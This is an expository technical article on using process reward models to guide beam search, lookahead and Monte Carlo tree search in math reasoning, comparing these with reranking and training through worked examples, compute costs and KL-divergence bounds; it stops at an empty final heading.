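# Beam and Tree Search Guided by Process Reward Models, Between Reranking and Training

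## Policies, verifiers and three ways to use a score

A process reward model is a neural network that reads a worked solution and gives a score after each step. Most research on these models concerns mathematics, where one mistake partway through usually makes the final answer wrong, and a computer can check that answer against a known one. The step scores have three uses. A system can use them to pick the best of several finished solutions (reranking) or to drop weak solutions while a language model is still writing them (search), and developers can use them to adjust the language model (training). Beam search and tree search both drop weak solutions early, and their strengths and failures are easiest to see in comparison with reranking and training.

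### The model that writes and the model that scores

The *policy* is the language model that writes the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which here is the next piece of text. The *base policy* is the model before any search or training against a scorer. A *step* is one unit of reasoning, usually a line or a paragraph, and a *prefix* is a partial solution that ends after some step. Conventions for where a step ends vary. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) trained their policy to start a new line for each step, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) split solutions at blank lines.

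Here is a small example problem. Mia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 6 notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get?

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. Six notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 30 = 42 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 42 = 8 dollars.

Suppose the policy also writes a flawed solution, with 6 × 5 = 35 in step 2. The rest of its arithmetic is correct given that error, so it arrives at a total of 47 dollars and change of 3 dollars.

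A *verifier* is any learned model that scores solutions or prefixes. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a verifier that developers train to score finished solutions, usually with no other label than whether the final answer is correct. A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score after each step. With invented but plausible numbers, the two would treat Mia's shopping like this:

| Score | Correct solution | Flawed solution |
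|---|---|---|
| ORM, whole solution | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| PRM, after step 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| PRM, after step 2 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| PRM, after step 3 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| PRM, after step 4 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The ORM's score of 0.20 indicates an error somewhere in the solution. The PRM's scores locate the error at step 2, and search depends on the fact that this low score is available before steps 3 and 4 are generated.

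Neither model checks arithmetic the way a calculator does. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates programs that check a result from learned models that predict whether it is right. It classes PRMs as learned models, which are open to gaming. A verifier's score is therefore a proxy for correctness. Lightman and colleagues give an example in which a solution to a probability problem counts only half of the favourable cases, and their largest PRM did not detect the mistake.

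### Two kinds of step label

What a score of 0.9 after some step means depends on the labels from which the PRM learned.

One kind of label records whether a step is valid. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered cases such as a technically valid step that is misleading or a poor suggestion. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained the PRM only on steps up to the first mistake. In Mia's flawed solution, a labeller would mark step 1 positive and step 2 negative and then stop, so the training data doesn't determine what the PRM should output after a first error.

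Human readers are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with repeated sampling, an approach that goes by the name of Monte Carlo estimation. They cut a solution after a given step and had a language model, the "completer", finish it eight times. Then they compared each final answer with the known one. If $s$ is the prefix, $\pi$ the policy that writes the continuations, $K$ the number of continuations and $c$ the number that end correctly, then

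$$V^{\pi}(s) \approx \frac{c}{K}$$

The quantity on the left is the *value* of the prefix, its chance of leading to a correct answer. The fraction $c/K$ is the soft label for the step. Many developers use a hard label instead, which is 1 if at least one continuation ends correctly and 0 otherwise. This method is cheaper than human reading but still takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports about 23,000 GPU hours for labelling close to a million steps with eight continuations each.

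The superscript $\pi$ is there because *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025), like reinforcement learning in general, defines a value only relative to a policy. If a strong completer continues from Mia's valid first step and reaches 8 dollars in seven of eight attempts, the soft label is 0.875. With a weaker completer that often gets the final subtraction wrong and succeeds only three times, the label for the same step drops to 0.375. If the flawed solution is cut after 6 × 5 = 35 and one of eight continuations corrects the error, the soft label is 0.125, which is appropriately low, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a valid step.

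Both distortions occur in practice. *Beyond the First Error* describes valid steps that get a bad label because the completer fails, and invalid steps that get a good one because the completer later corrects itself. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86 per cent accurate with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, since each extra attempt is another chance to recover from a bad step by luck or by correcting the error. Larger completers produced better labels. According to *SCAN* (2025), a PRM trained on such data estimates the completer's potential to reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise calls the labels highly sensitive to the sampling policy.

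A Monte Carlo label is therefore a *value estimate*, and it would differ from a validity label even with unlimited sampling. The step "Mia buys ten items in all" is true but doesn't help find the change. A clever approach may be valid and still have a low value because this particular policy can't carry it through. Value may be more useful than validity for search, because it estimates the chance that the policy will finish the solution correctly, provided the completer resembles that policy. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses both, training one model on a validity label and a value label for each step.

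Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels with one trained on human labels. They tested each on choosing the best of eight finished solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. The Monte Carlo PRM chose correctly slightly more often (65.9 per cent, against 64.9), but the difference is too small to rely on, especially as a plain majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2. The human-label PRM was much better at locating errors (56.5 against 40.1, on a measure that balances flawed and flawless solutions), even though its training set was less than a third of the size.

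### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a system has to combine the step scores into a single number. The usual rules are to take the last step's score, the lowest score, or the product of all of them, and they can produce different rankings. Suppose solution A scores 0.90 on each of four steps, and solution B scores 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.97. B ranks higher under the last-step rule, but A ranks higher under the minimum rule because of B's low third score. The product rule gives a near tie, with 0.67 for B and 0.66 for A.

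The appropriate rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that one step is valid, the product is the probability that every step is valid, and Lightman and colleagues defined their solution score this way. The product slightly penalizes longer solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, while four steps at 0.90 multiply to 0.66. If the scores are value estimates, the one after step 4 already reflects steps 1 to 3, so multiplying all four counts the same doubt several times. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step rule did better for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, and that the product and the minimum did better for PRMs with labels from people or a language model judge.

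The choice of rule for combining step scores matters more in some cases than in others. With the human-labelled PRM of Lightman and colleagues, the product solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems and the minimum 77.6, a difference of three problems. Wang and colleagues used the minimum with Monte Carlo labels, contrary to later advice, and still beat majority voting. The minimum rule can also blur the difference between a PRM and an ORM. In several publicly available PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 per cent of solutions, so the rule often ranked solutions by the score of the answer line alone.

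### Reranking, search and training

The three uses of a score differ in when the score acts and in what it changes.

| Use | When the score acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking | After the policy has finished its solutions | The choice among finished answers |
| Search | While the solutions are incomplete | The prefixes that the policy continues |
| Training | Before the policy meets the user's question | The policy's weights |

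The standard form of reranking is *best-of-N*, which samples N complete solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. *Weighted best-of-N* adds up the scores of samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. If three of Mia's solutions end in 8 dollars with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and one ends in 3 dollars with a score of 0.9, best-of-N returns 3 and weighted best-of-N returns 8. Neither method can return an answer that the policy never wrote, so accuracy is limited by *coverage*, the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with eight solutions, coverage was 74.7 per cent, which was the most any reranker could have achieved with those samples and about eight points above majority voting.

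Search uses scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. Once the policy has written several versions of step 2, the system compares their scores, drops the prefix that contains 6 × 5 = 35 and samples further steps only from prefixes that scored well. The policy's weights don't change, but it finishes a different set of solutions, which may include a correct one that independent sampling would have missed. Scoring errors also matter more in beam search, because the policy never completes a good prefix that is undervalued, whereas the answer from a complete solution that a reranker undervalues can still count in a weighted vote. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish such irreversible pruning from tree-search methods that can return to an earlier branch.

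In training, the scores serve as rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring steps become more likely. The change lasts beyond any single question, so the policy can afterwards answer without a verifier. Wang and colleagues used one PRM design for both reranking and reinforcement learning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as the policy changes, its text moves further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

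All three uses favour high scores, but the score is only a proxy for correctness. Someone who picks the top-rated restaurant from five thousand, rather than from five, is more likely to end up with one whose rating rests on a few biased reviews. The same effect with a verifier is called *over-optimization*, in which the scores of the chosen solutions keep rising while their true accuracy levels off or falls.

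Even with reranking alone, accuracy can fall as the number of candidate solutions grows. Wang and colleagues varied that number from 1 to 256 and found that accuracy rose with 70-billion-parameter reward models but tended to decline with 7-billion-parameter ones. Lightman and colleagues saw a slight decline on the easiest fifth of their problems when an ORM chose the solution, but none when their PRM did. Accuracy declines when the extra samples include wrong solutions that the verifier scores above the right ones.

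Search applies the score many times within a single solution, so there are more chances for a good verifier to help and for a bad one to do harm. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on the *generation budget*, the amount of sampling allowed per question. When does search beat reranking at the same budget? And where search loses its lead at large budgets, does that predict that training on the same scores will also fail?

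## How step-scored beam and tree search works

The possible solutions to a problem form a tree. The question is the root, each branch adds one step, and the path from the root to any point is a prefix. Even an easy problem has far more paths than a policy could write out, so a search method needs a rule for choosing which prefixes to extend. After every step, beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes to extend and discards the rest. In ordinary text generation, it adds one word or word fragment at a time and ranks candidates by the language model's probabilities. The step-level version adds a whole step at a time and ranks candidates by their PRM scores.

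### The algorithm

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely copied version with two settings. N is the number of candidate prefixes the PRM scores in each round, and M is the number of continuations generated from each surviving prefix.

1. The policy writes N candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores each candidate.
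3. The system keeps the N/M prefixes with the highest scores and discards the others.
4. The policy writes M different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to N.
5. The system repeats 2 to 4 until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit on rounds, which Snell and colleagues set at 40.
6. Weighted best-of-N chooses among the N finished solutions, with the PRM's last step score as the score of each solution.

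The scores in this version are value estimates. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on soft Monte Carlo labels, using 16 continuations per step. The same base policy generated both those continuations and the solutions in the search. They had first trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, but it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspect the cause was a mismatch between models, since GPT-4 generated the solutions in that dataset and their own policy was a PaLM 2 model.

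Here is one run on Mia's shopping problem (4 pens at 3 dollars, 6 notebooks at 5 dollars, a 50-dollar note), with N = 4 and M = 2, so two prefixes survive each round. The scores are invented.

| Round | Prefix | New step | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Four pens cost 12 dollars. | 0.95 | kept |
| 1 | B | Mia buys 10 items in all. | 0.85 | kept |
| 1 | C | After paying for the pens, Mia has 38 dollars left. | 0.78 | discarded |
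| 1 | D | Four pens cost 7 dollars. | 0.10 | discarded |
| 2 | A1 | Six notebooks cost 30, so the total is 42. | 0.96 | kept |
| 2 | A2 | Six notebooks cost 35, so the total is 47. | 0.08 | discarded |
| 2 | B1 | Items cost 4 dollars on average, so the total is 40. | 0.30 | kept |
| 2 | B2 | Items cost 5 dollars each, so the total is 50. | 0.15 | discarded |
| 3 | A1a | The change is 8 dollars. | 0.97 | finished |
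| 3 | A1b | The change is 12 dollars. | 0.20 | finished |
| 3 | B1a | The change is 10 dollars. | 0.25 | finished |
| 3 | B1b | The change is 10 dollars. | 0.22 | finished |

The answer 8 has a total weight of 0.97, 10 has 0.47 and 12 has 0.20, so the system returns 8.

Prefix C is valid and closer to the answer than A, but the PRM ranked it below B, which is true but doesn't help solve the problem. The search therefore dropped C before the policy could finish it. This did no harm here because A leads to the same answer, but if both continuations of A had gone wrong, no remaining prefix would have led to 8 dollars. B1 survived round 2 with a score of only 0.30 because the rule always keeps two prefixes, however low the second one scores.

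*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that the PRM must correctly compare both candidates that share a prefix and differ in one step, such as A1 and A2, and separate lines of reasoning, such as A1 and B1. A scorer could be good at spotting the slip in A2 but bad at ranking unrelated approaches such as A, B and C. The basic rule also allows all the survivors to descend from one parent, so some variants reserve places to keep the survivors diverse.

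### The two limits, and what lies between

With M = 1, beam search keeps all N/1 = N prefixes and gives each one continuation. The policy therefore writes N independent solutions, and the final choice among them is weighted best-of-N, so reranking is beam search without pruning.

With M = N, a single prefix survives each round and every new candidate extends it. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) calls this "greedy search". *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) calls it "depth-first search", which elsewhere usually means a method that backtracks from dead ends. The N finished solutions differ only in their last step, so a vote among them adds little.

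The more prefixes a search keeps at each step, the more verifier error it can withstand. According to the analysis in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a search that keeps only one prefix can lose every good prefix if the verifier overrates a single bad one. If the search keeps more, losing every good prefix takes as many overrated bad ones as the number it keeps.

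Snell and colleagues tried two rules for M. One fixes M at 4, so a quarter of the candidates survive at any budget. The other sets M to the square root of N, so selection becomes stricter as the budget grows. Half the candidates survive when N is 4, but only one in sixteen when N is 256. At N = 256, the fixed rule keeps 64 prefixes and the square-root rule keeps 16. Two curves labeled "beam search" can therefore come from searches that differ quite a lot in how strictly they select by score, even at the same budget.

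### "Beam width" has no fixed meaning

Papers define beam width differently. Snell and colleagues use it for M, the number of continuations sampled from each surviving prefix. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses it for the number of prefixes that survive each round, and calls the number of continuations "expansion width". If the PRM scores 64 candidates per round and a paper reports a beam width of 4, then 16 prefixes survive under the first definition and 4 under the second.

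Other papers use the same letters for different quantities. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), on PRM calibration, K is the number of survivors, whereas in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) it is the total number of candidates. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues keep N beams and sample four candidate steps for each.

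| Work | Candidates per round (N here) | Survivors (N/M here) | Continuations per survivor (M here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | N | N/M | M, "beam width" |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | b × e | b, "beam width" | e, "expansion width" |
| *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* | B × c | B, "beam size" | c |
| *Know What You Don't Know* | N | K | M |
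| *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* | K | b | K/b |
| Khalifa and colleagues | N × M | N, "beams" | M |

In their description of the algorithm, Snell and colleagues write that the top N/M candidates survive, but in a figure caption in the same paper they write that the top M survive. These numbers are equal only when M is the square root of N.

Methods also differ in how they end the search. Snell and colleagues choose among N finished solutions by weighted vote. The search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* yields only as many solutions as there are survivors. Khalifa and colleagues take the most common answer among the beams and ignore the scores at that point.

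### Looking ahead before scoring

Prefix C lost its place because its score didn't yet reflect its promise. Lookahead search addresses this by extending each candidate before scoring it. The policy writes up to k further steps, the PRM scores the end of that extension, and the search uses that score for the candidate. Beam search is the case k = 0. To reduce the role of chance in the score, Snell and colleagues generate the extension at temperature 0, meaning that the policy takes its most probable continuation at each point.

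With k = 1, the policy might extend C with "Six notebooks cost 30, so 8 dollars are left", which could score 0.96. It might extend B with the bad guess about average prices, which could score 0.30. The search would then keep C and drop B.

The same idea exists for ordinary text generation, where *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) defines a prefix's score as the highest score reachable within the next d words or word fragments. This is beam search when d = 0 and exhaustive search when d covers the whole text. The PRM version follows only one extension per candidate, so it doesn't approach exhaustive search as k grows, and a good prefix can still lose if its extension contains a mistake. With a large enough k, the PRM scores one finished answer for each candidate step.

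### Returning to earlier branches

Beam search and lookahead search can't bring C back once it is gone, but other methods keep discarded branches available.

Best-first search keeps a list of every prefix that the policy has not yet extended and always extends the one with the highest score, whatever its length. On Mia's problem it would extend A, then A1, and finish. C would stay in the list at 0.78 and be extended if the continuations of A scored below that. This works only if scores are comparable across lengths. Value estimates are comparable in principle, but products of step validities shrink as a solution grows, so the search would keep jumping back to unextended one-step prefixes. The classical method A* accounts for length explicitly by adding the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues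 (2026), describes several adaptations of A* to language models.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which researchers first developed for game-playing programs, goes back to the root again and again. Each pass has four phases:

- **Selection:** starting from the question, the system walks down the existing tree and picks one child at each fork.
- **Expansion:** at the edge of the tree, the policy writes one or more new steps.
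- **Evaluation:** a PRM scores the new prefix, or the policy finishes the solution and a verifier scores the answer.
- **Backpropagation:** the system passes that score up the path and updates the record of every prefix on it.

Selection has to balance prefixes that have done well against prefixes that the search has hardly tried. A common rule picks the child $i$ with the largest value of

$$Q_i + c\,p_i\,\frac{\sqrt{v}}{1+v_i}$$

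where $Q_i$ is the average score found so far below that child, $p_i$ is the policy's probability for the step, $v$ is the number of earlier passes through the fork, $v_i$ is the number that went to child $i$, and $c$ sets the strength of the second term. Suppose nine passes have gone through Mia's question, seven of them to A with an average of 0.90 and one to C with 0.78. If $c$ is 1 and each of the four first steps has a probability of 0.25, A gets 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99 and C gets 0.78 + 0.38 = 1.16. The next pass goes to C, although its average is lower. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues list typical settings of 1 to 4 for $c$ and 16 to 128 passes per problem.

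*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler form of backtracking, a random walk that at each move either adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Erasing can help in one of the paper's examples, where the scorer lags one step behind. It gives all continuations of a prefix the same score and reveals a mistake only after the next step. Choosing among continuations is then no better than chance, but a method that can erase a step still benefits from the delayed score.

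### What a frozen scorer leaves to explore

In game-playing programs, MCTS visits unpromising moves partly to improve its estimates of their value. The program learns these values from the results of play, and an average over two visits may be badly wrong. Snell and colleagues argue that this reason for exploring largely disappears when the scorer is a frozen PRM, because it gives the same prefix the same score at every visit. On this view, lookahead search is MCTS without the random exploration, and it represents fairly well what MCTS would do at test time.

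The argument covers only part of what exploration does. Revisiting C wouldn't change the PRM's score for C, but it would produce a continuation whose score is new evidence about whether C was worth keeping. Because the policy samples randomly, another attempt may also find a good step that the first attempts missed. According to *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, a method such as MCTS can help if it widens the gap in score between good and bad prefixes, or if it reduces the verifier's bias or noise. Extra passes that do neither leave the basic problem unchanged.

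Wei and colleagues rate MCTS as more robust than simpler searches when early scores are sparse or misleading, but prefer simpler searches when time is short or scores are well calibrated. Snell and colleagues leave open whether lookahead would do better with a PRM trained on MCTS runs.

### What a search costs

A fair comparison between beam search and best-of-N needs a common unit. In each round of beam search, the policy adds one step to each of N prefixes. If solutions are about equally long, a whole search generates as much text as N complete answers, so Snell and colleagues give both methods the same generation budget, N. The run on Mia's problem generated twelve steps, as many as four independent three-step solutions.

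Lookahead adds up to k steps for each of N candidates, so its budget is N × (k + 1). At a budget of 256 and k = 3, the search can consider only 64 candidates per round. Lookahead has to improve the scores enough to make up for having a quarter as many candidates, and in Snell and colleagues' tests it generally didn't.

Running the scorer also takes compute. Best-of-N needs one score per finished solution, so it needed four for Mia's problem, while beam search needed twelve. With 64 candidates and ten steps, best-of-N needs 64 scores and beam search needs 640. If the PRM outputs only a number, the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in scores, because the system can store the PRM's internal results for a prefix and process only the new step each time. Snell and colleagues count every method's compute as twice that of generation to cover the scorer.

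That flat rate fails for PRMs that write out their reasoning before they give a score. Wei and colleagues propose a more general estimate of the computation per problem:

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{scorer}}T_{\text{scorer}} + C_{\text{check}}$$

Here $P$ is a model's number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it processes, and $C_{\text{check}}$ covers outside checks such as running a program. Khalifa and colleagues guided a policy of 3 billion parameters with a reasoning PRM of 1.5 billion that may write up to 8,192 tokens per judgement. If a step has 50 tokens and a judgement has 1,000, judging the step takes ten times as much computation as generating it, and about 80 times as much at the full 8,192 tokens. A comparison that counts only the policy's samples would leave out nearly all of the computation.

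Wei and colleagues want papers to report elapsed time alongside computation. Independent samples can run in parallel from start to finish, but in beam search every candidate has to wait at the end of each step until the PRM has scored the whole group. Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller policy for beam search than for best-of-N on the same mathematics problems because search can be slow.

Budgets also look smaller than they are when a paper counts only the paths that survive. Going by their description, Khalifa and colleagues' search with "16 beams" generates 64 candidate steps per round and discards 48. Counting only the surviving beams would distort a comparison with best-of-16, which generates about a quarter as much text, but it doesn't distort their comparison between PRMs, since each PRM gets the same number of beams.

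### Why pruning can pay: a ten-step example

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the policy gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. A single solution is then correct with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent.

With best-of-4 and a final judge that never errs, the system succeeds if at least one of four solutions is correct:

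$$1-(1-0.8^{10})^4 \approx 0.37$$

Now let the policy write four versions of each step, and let a perfect step judge pick a right one whenever there is one. This is the single-prefix limit, M = N = 4, and it generates the same forty steps. All four versions are wrong with probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, so the whole solution is correct with probability

$$(1-0.2^4)^{10} \approx 0.98$$

Independent sampling would need 37 complete solutions to match search with a step judge. The search does better because it can combine a correct first step from one attempt with a correct second step from another, while best-of-4 succeeds only if one solution gets all ten steps right.

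In this example, someone who samples whole solutions until one is correct needs $1/0.8^{10}$, or about 9.3, solutions on average, which is 93 steps. Someone who resamples each step until it is right needs an average of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ attempts per step, or 12.5 steps in all. Rohatgi and colleagues state the general result that the number of steps generated grows exponentially with the length of the solution under the first method and linearly under the second.

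An imperfect judge can use up the whole advantage. If the step judge discards all the good candidates 10 per cent of the time, the chance of success is

$$(0.9984 \times 0.9)^{10} \approx 0.34$$

which is slightly worse than best-of-4. The break-even point is an error rate of about 9.4 per cent per step. This comparison still grants best-of-4 a perfect final judge. If that judge also throws away every correct answer 10 per cent of the time, best-of-4 falls only from 37 to 33 per cent, because its judge acts once and the step judge acts ten times.

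These figures are illustrative and assume that the steps are independent. Real policies sometimes correct an earlier mistake, which makes a bad step less harmful, and a search that keeps several candidates can still succeed despite some of the judge's errors. Difficulty is also rarely spread so evenly. If nine of the ten steps were certain and one had an 11 per cent chance of being right, best-of-4 would still succeed 37 per cent of the time, and search with a perfect step judge would do no better, because both would get four attempts at the same hard step.

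## How far reranking, search and training move the output from the base model

In the ten-step example, the base policy writes a fully correct solution only about one time in nine, while search with a perfect step judge nearly always returns one. The search output is therefore further from what the base policy would produce alone. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

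Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base policy writes output $y$ for a given question, and $q(y)$ the probability that a method such as reranking or search returns it. The KL divergence is

$$D(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the method and its probability under the base policy, taken over the outputs the method returns. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the method changes nothing. If a method always returned one particular solution that the base policy writes one time in twenty, its divergence would be log 20, or 3.0 nats.

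### The bound for best-of-N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log N − (N−1)/N is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Many papers had given it as the exact value.

The idea of the proof is to lay all possible outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in order of verifier score, and to give each one a stretch as long as its probability under the base policy. Sampling from the base policy then amounts to picking a random point and returning the output whose stretch contains it. Best-of-N picks N random points and returns the output at the rightmost one. A single random point has density 1 everywhere, while the rightmost of N points has density $Nv^{N-1}$ at position $v$. The divergence between those two densities is

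$$\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\log\left(Nv^{N-1}\right)dv=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

But the method returns an output, and all points on the same stretch give the same output. Merging points this way can reduce the difference between two distributions but can't increase it, so the divergence between the output distributions is at most the divergence between the point distributions.

Beirami and colleagues show how far the formula can exceed the true divergence, using a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which the verifier scores higher. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N samples are the worse one, which happens with probability $1/2^N$. Always returning the better output would only double its probability, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. At N = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives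 0.64, and at N = 64 the values are 0.69 and 3.17.

The bound is close to exact when N samples are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which is usually true of whole worked solutions because their wording varies so much. It is loose when N times the probability of the returned output is well above 1, which is often true of final answers. Suppose the base policy reaches 8 dollars on Mia's shopping problem half the time, and best-of-64 always does. The distribution over solution texts may have moved by almost 3.2 nats, but the distribution over final answers has moved by only 0.69 nats.

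### Choosing at every step

A search that keeps a single prefix (M = N) applies best-of-N to each step in turn. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence becomes a sum with one term per step. The average of each term is at most the best-of-N bound. Beirami and colleagues state the result for blocks of $B$ tokens:

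$$D(q\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\left\lceil\frac{|y|}{B}\right\rceil\right]\left(\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the output in tokens, and the half-brackets round up to a whole number of blocks. The bound for one choice is multiplied by the expected number of blocks. The expectation is over the search's outputs, so a verifier that favours long solutions raises the bound. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from or how good they are, and the same reasoning applies to steps of varying length.

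Choosing the best of four at each of ten steps therefore has a bound of 10 × (log 4 − 3/4), or about 6.4 nats. Best-of-N over whole solutions has the same bound when N is about 1,575.

| Candidates per choice | Bound for one choice among whole solutions | Bound for a choice at each of ten steps | Whole solutions needed to reach the ten-step bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 1.9 nats | 18 |
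| 4 | 0.64 nats | 6.4 nats | 1,575 |
| 8 | 1.20 nats | 12.0 nats | about 460,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 18.4 nats | about 250 million |

The two methods in each row generate the same amount of text. Search that generates as much text as four full solutions may move the output as far from the base model as reranking could with well over a thousand.

Selecting at each step can take far fewer samples than selecting among whole solutions, as coin flips illustrate. Someone who flips two coins for each of 100 positions, and keeps a head whenever there is one, gets 75 heads on average from 200 flips. Someone who flips runs of 100 coins until one has at least 75 heads needs about 3.5 million runs. Long runs nearly always have close to the average share of heads, and long solutions are similarly close to average quality if their quality is the sum of many independent parts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling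 for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a reward that averages over independent symbols, the number of samples needed for a fixed gain grows exponentially with length if the method selects whole sequences, but doesn't grow with length if it selects symbol by symbol. The paper draws a parallel with PRMs, where a symbol would be a reasoning step. It also notes that real language models don't produce independent symbols and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive.

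### What the comparison with 1,575 solutions leaves out

Both 6.4-nat figures are upper bounds, and the true distances can be much smaller. In the ten-step example, a perfect judge with four candidates raises the chance of a right step from 0.8 to 0.9984. If we count only which steps are right, the distance from the base policy is 0.21 nats per step, or 2.1 nats in all, a third of the bound. By the same measure, best-of-1,575 with a perfect final judge would be 2.2 nats away, so the two methods are still about equally far from the base policy.

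Distance from the base policy also has no fixed relation to the compute used. Beirami and colleagues show that sampling until an output passes a threshold gives a divergence of exactly log(1/w), where w is the share of the base policy's outputs that pass. Resampling each of the ten steps until it is right and resampling whole solutions until one is right produce the same distribution of outputs, 2.2 nats from the base policy, but resampling each step generates far fewer steps in total.

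A beam with several survivors needs a separate calculation, because the prefixes compete with each other and the system makes a further choice among the finished solutions. We can still get a rough limit by counting copies of any one solution with T steps. The first round contains, on average, N times as many copies of its first step as a single sample would. In each later round, a surviving copy gets M chances to continue with the right next step. No solution can therefore become more than $N \times M^{T-1}$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, and

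$$D(q\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\log N+(T-1)\log M$$

With N = 4 and ten steps, the limit is 1.4 nats for M = 1, 7.6 for M = 2 and 13.9 for M = 4. The last is loose, since the sharper result above gives 6.4. The limit still shows why M matters so much for long solutions, because log N is added once and log M is added at every later step. At N = 256, Snell and colleagues' two rules for M give limits of 18 nats (M = 4) and 30 nats (M = 16) over ten steps.

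Two methods can also be equally far from the base policy but favour different solutions. Comparing ten choices among four with one choice among 1,575 therefore makes sense only if the step scores and the final scores favour the same solutions. Step scores that estimate value well come closer to meeting this condition than step scores that measure validity.

### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, tested this kind of selection on dialogue and summarization. Their method uses a *prefix scorer*, a value model that predicts the reward a partial response will receive if the base policy finishes it. They trained one version on the final rewards of sampled responses. They trained another, CD-Q, to match each prefix's score to the average score one token later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities for that token.

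The scorer can adjust the probability of every next token, or it can choose between blocks of tokens. The blockwise method is the same as a search that keeps only one candidate at a time, except that the candidates are blocks of a fixed number of tokens instead of steps.

Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection can reach the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. Their clearest evidence is a test that used response length as the reward. With six candidates per block, CD-Q produced responses about as long as those of best-of-50, at a similar KL divergence. The formulas fit this result if a response runs to about three blocks, since the KL bound is 2.9 nats for both three choices among six and one choice among fifty.

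They chose length because it is a clear measure, free of noise and over-optimization. The advantage didn't fully carry over to learned rewards. On both helpfulness and harmlessness and summarization, blockwise selection improved a lot on the base policy but didn't match best-of-N at the same KL divergence. The prefix scorers may have been the weak point. When judging finished responses, they agreed with human preferences about 63 per cent of the time on test data, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model they learned from.

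Smaller blocks also gave a worse trade-off between quality and KL divergence. This could be partly an artefact, because Mudgal and colleagues plotted the upper bound on KL divergence for blockwise selection. The bound is looser for short blocks, where the base policy often has only a few plausible continuations, so the true divergence may have been smaller than plotted.

### Training with a KL penalty

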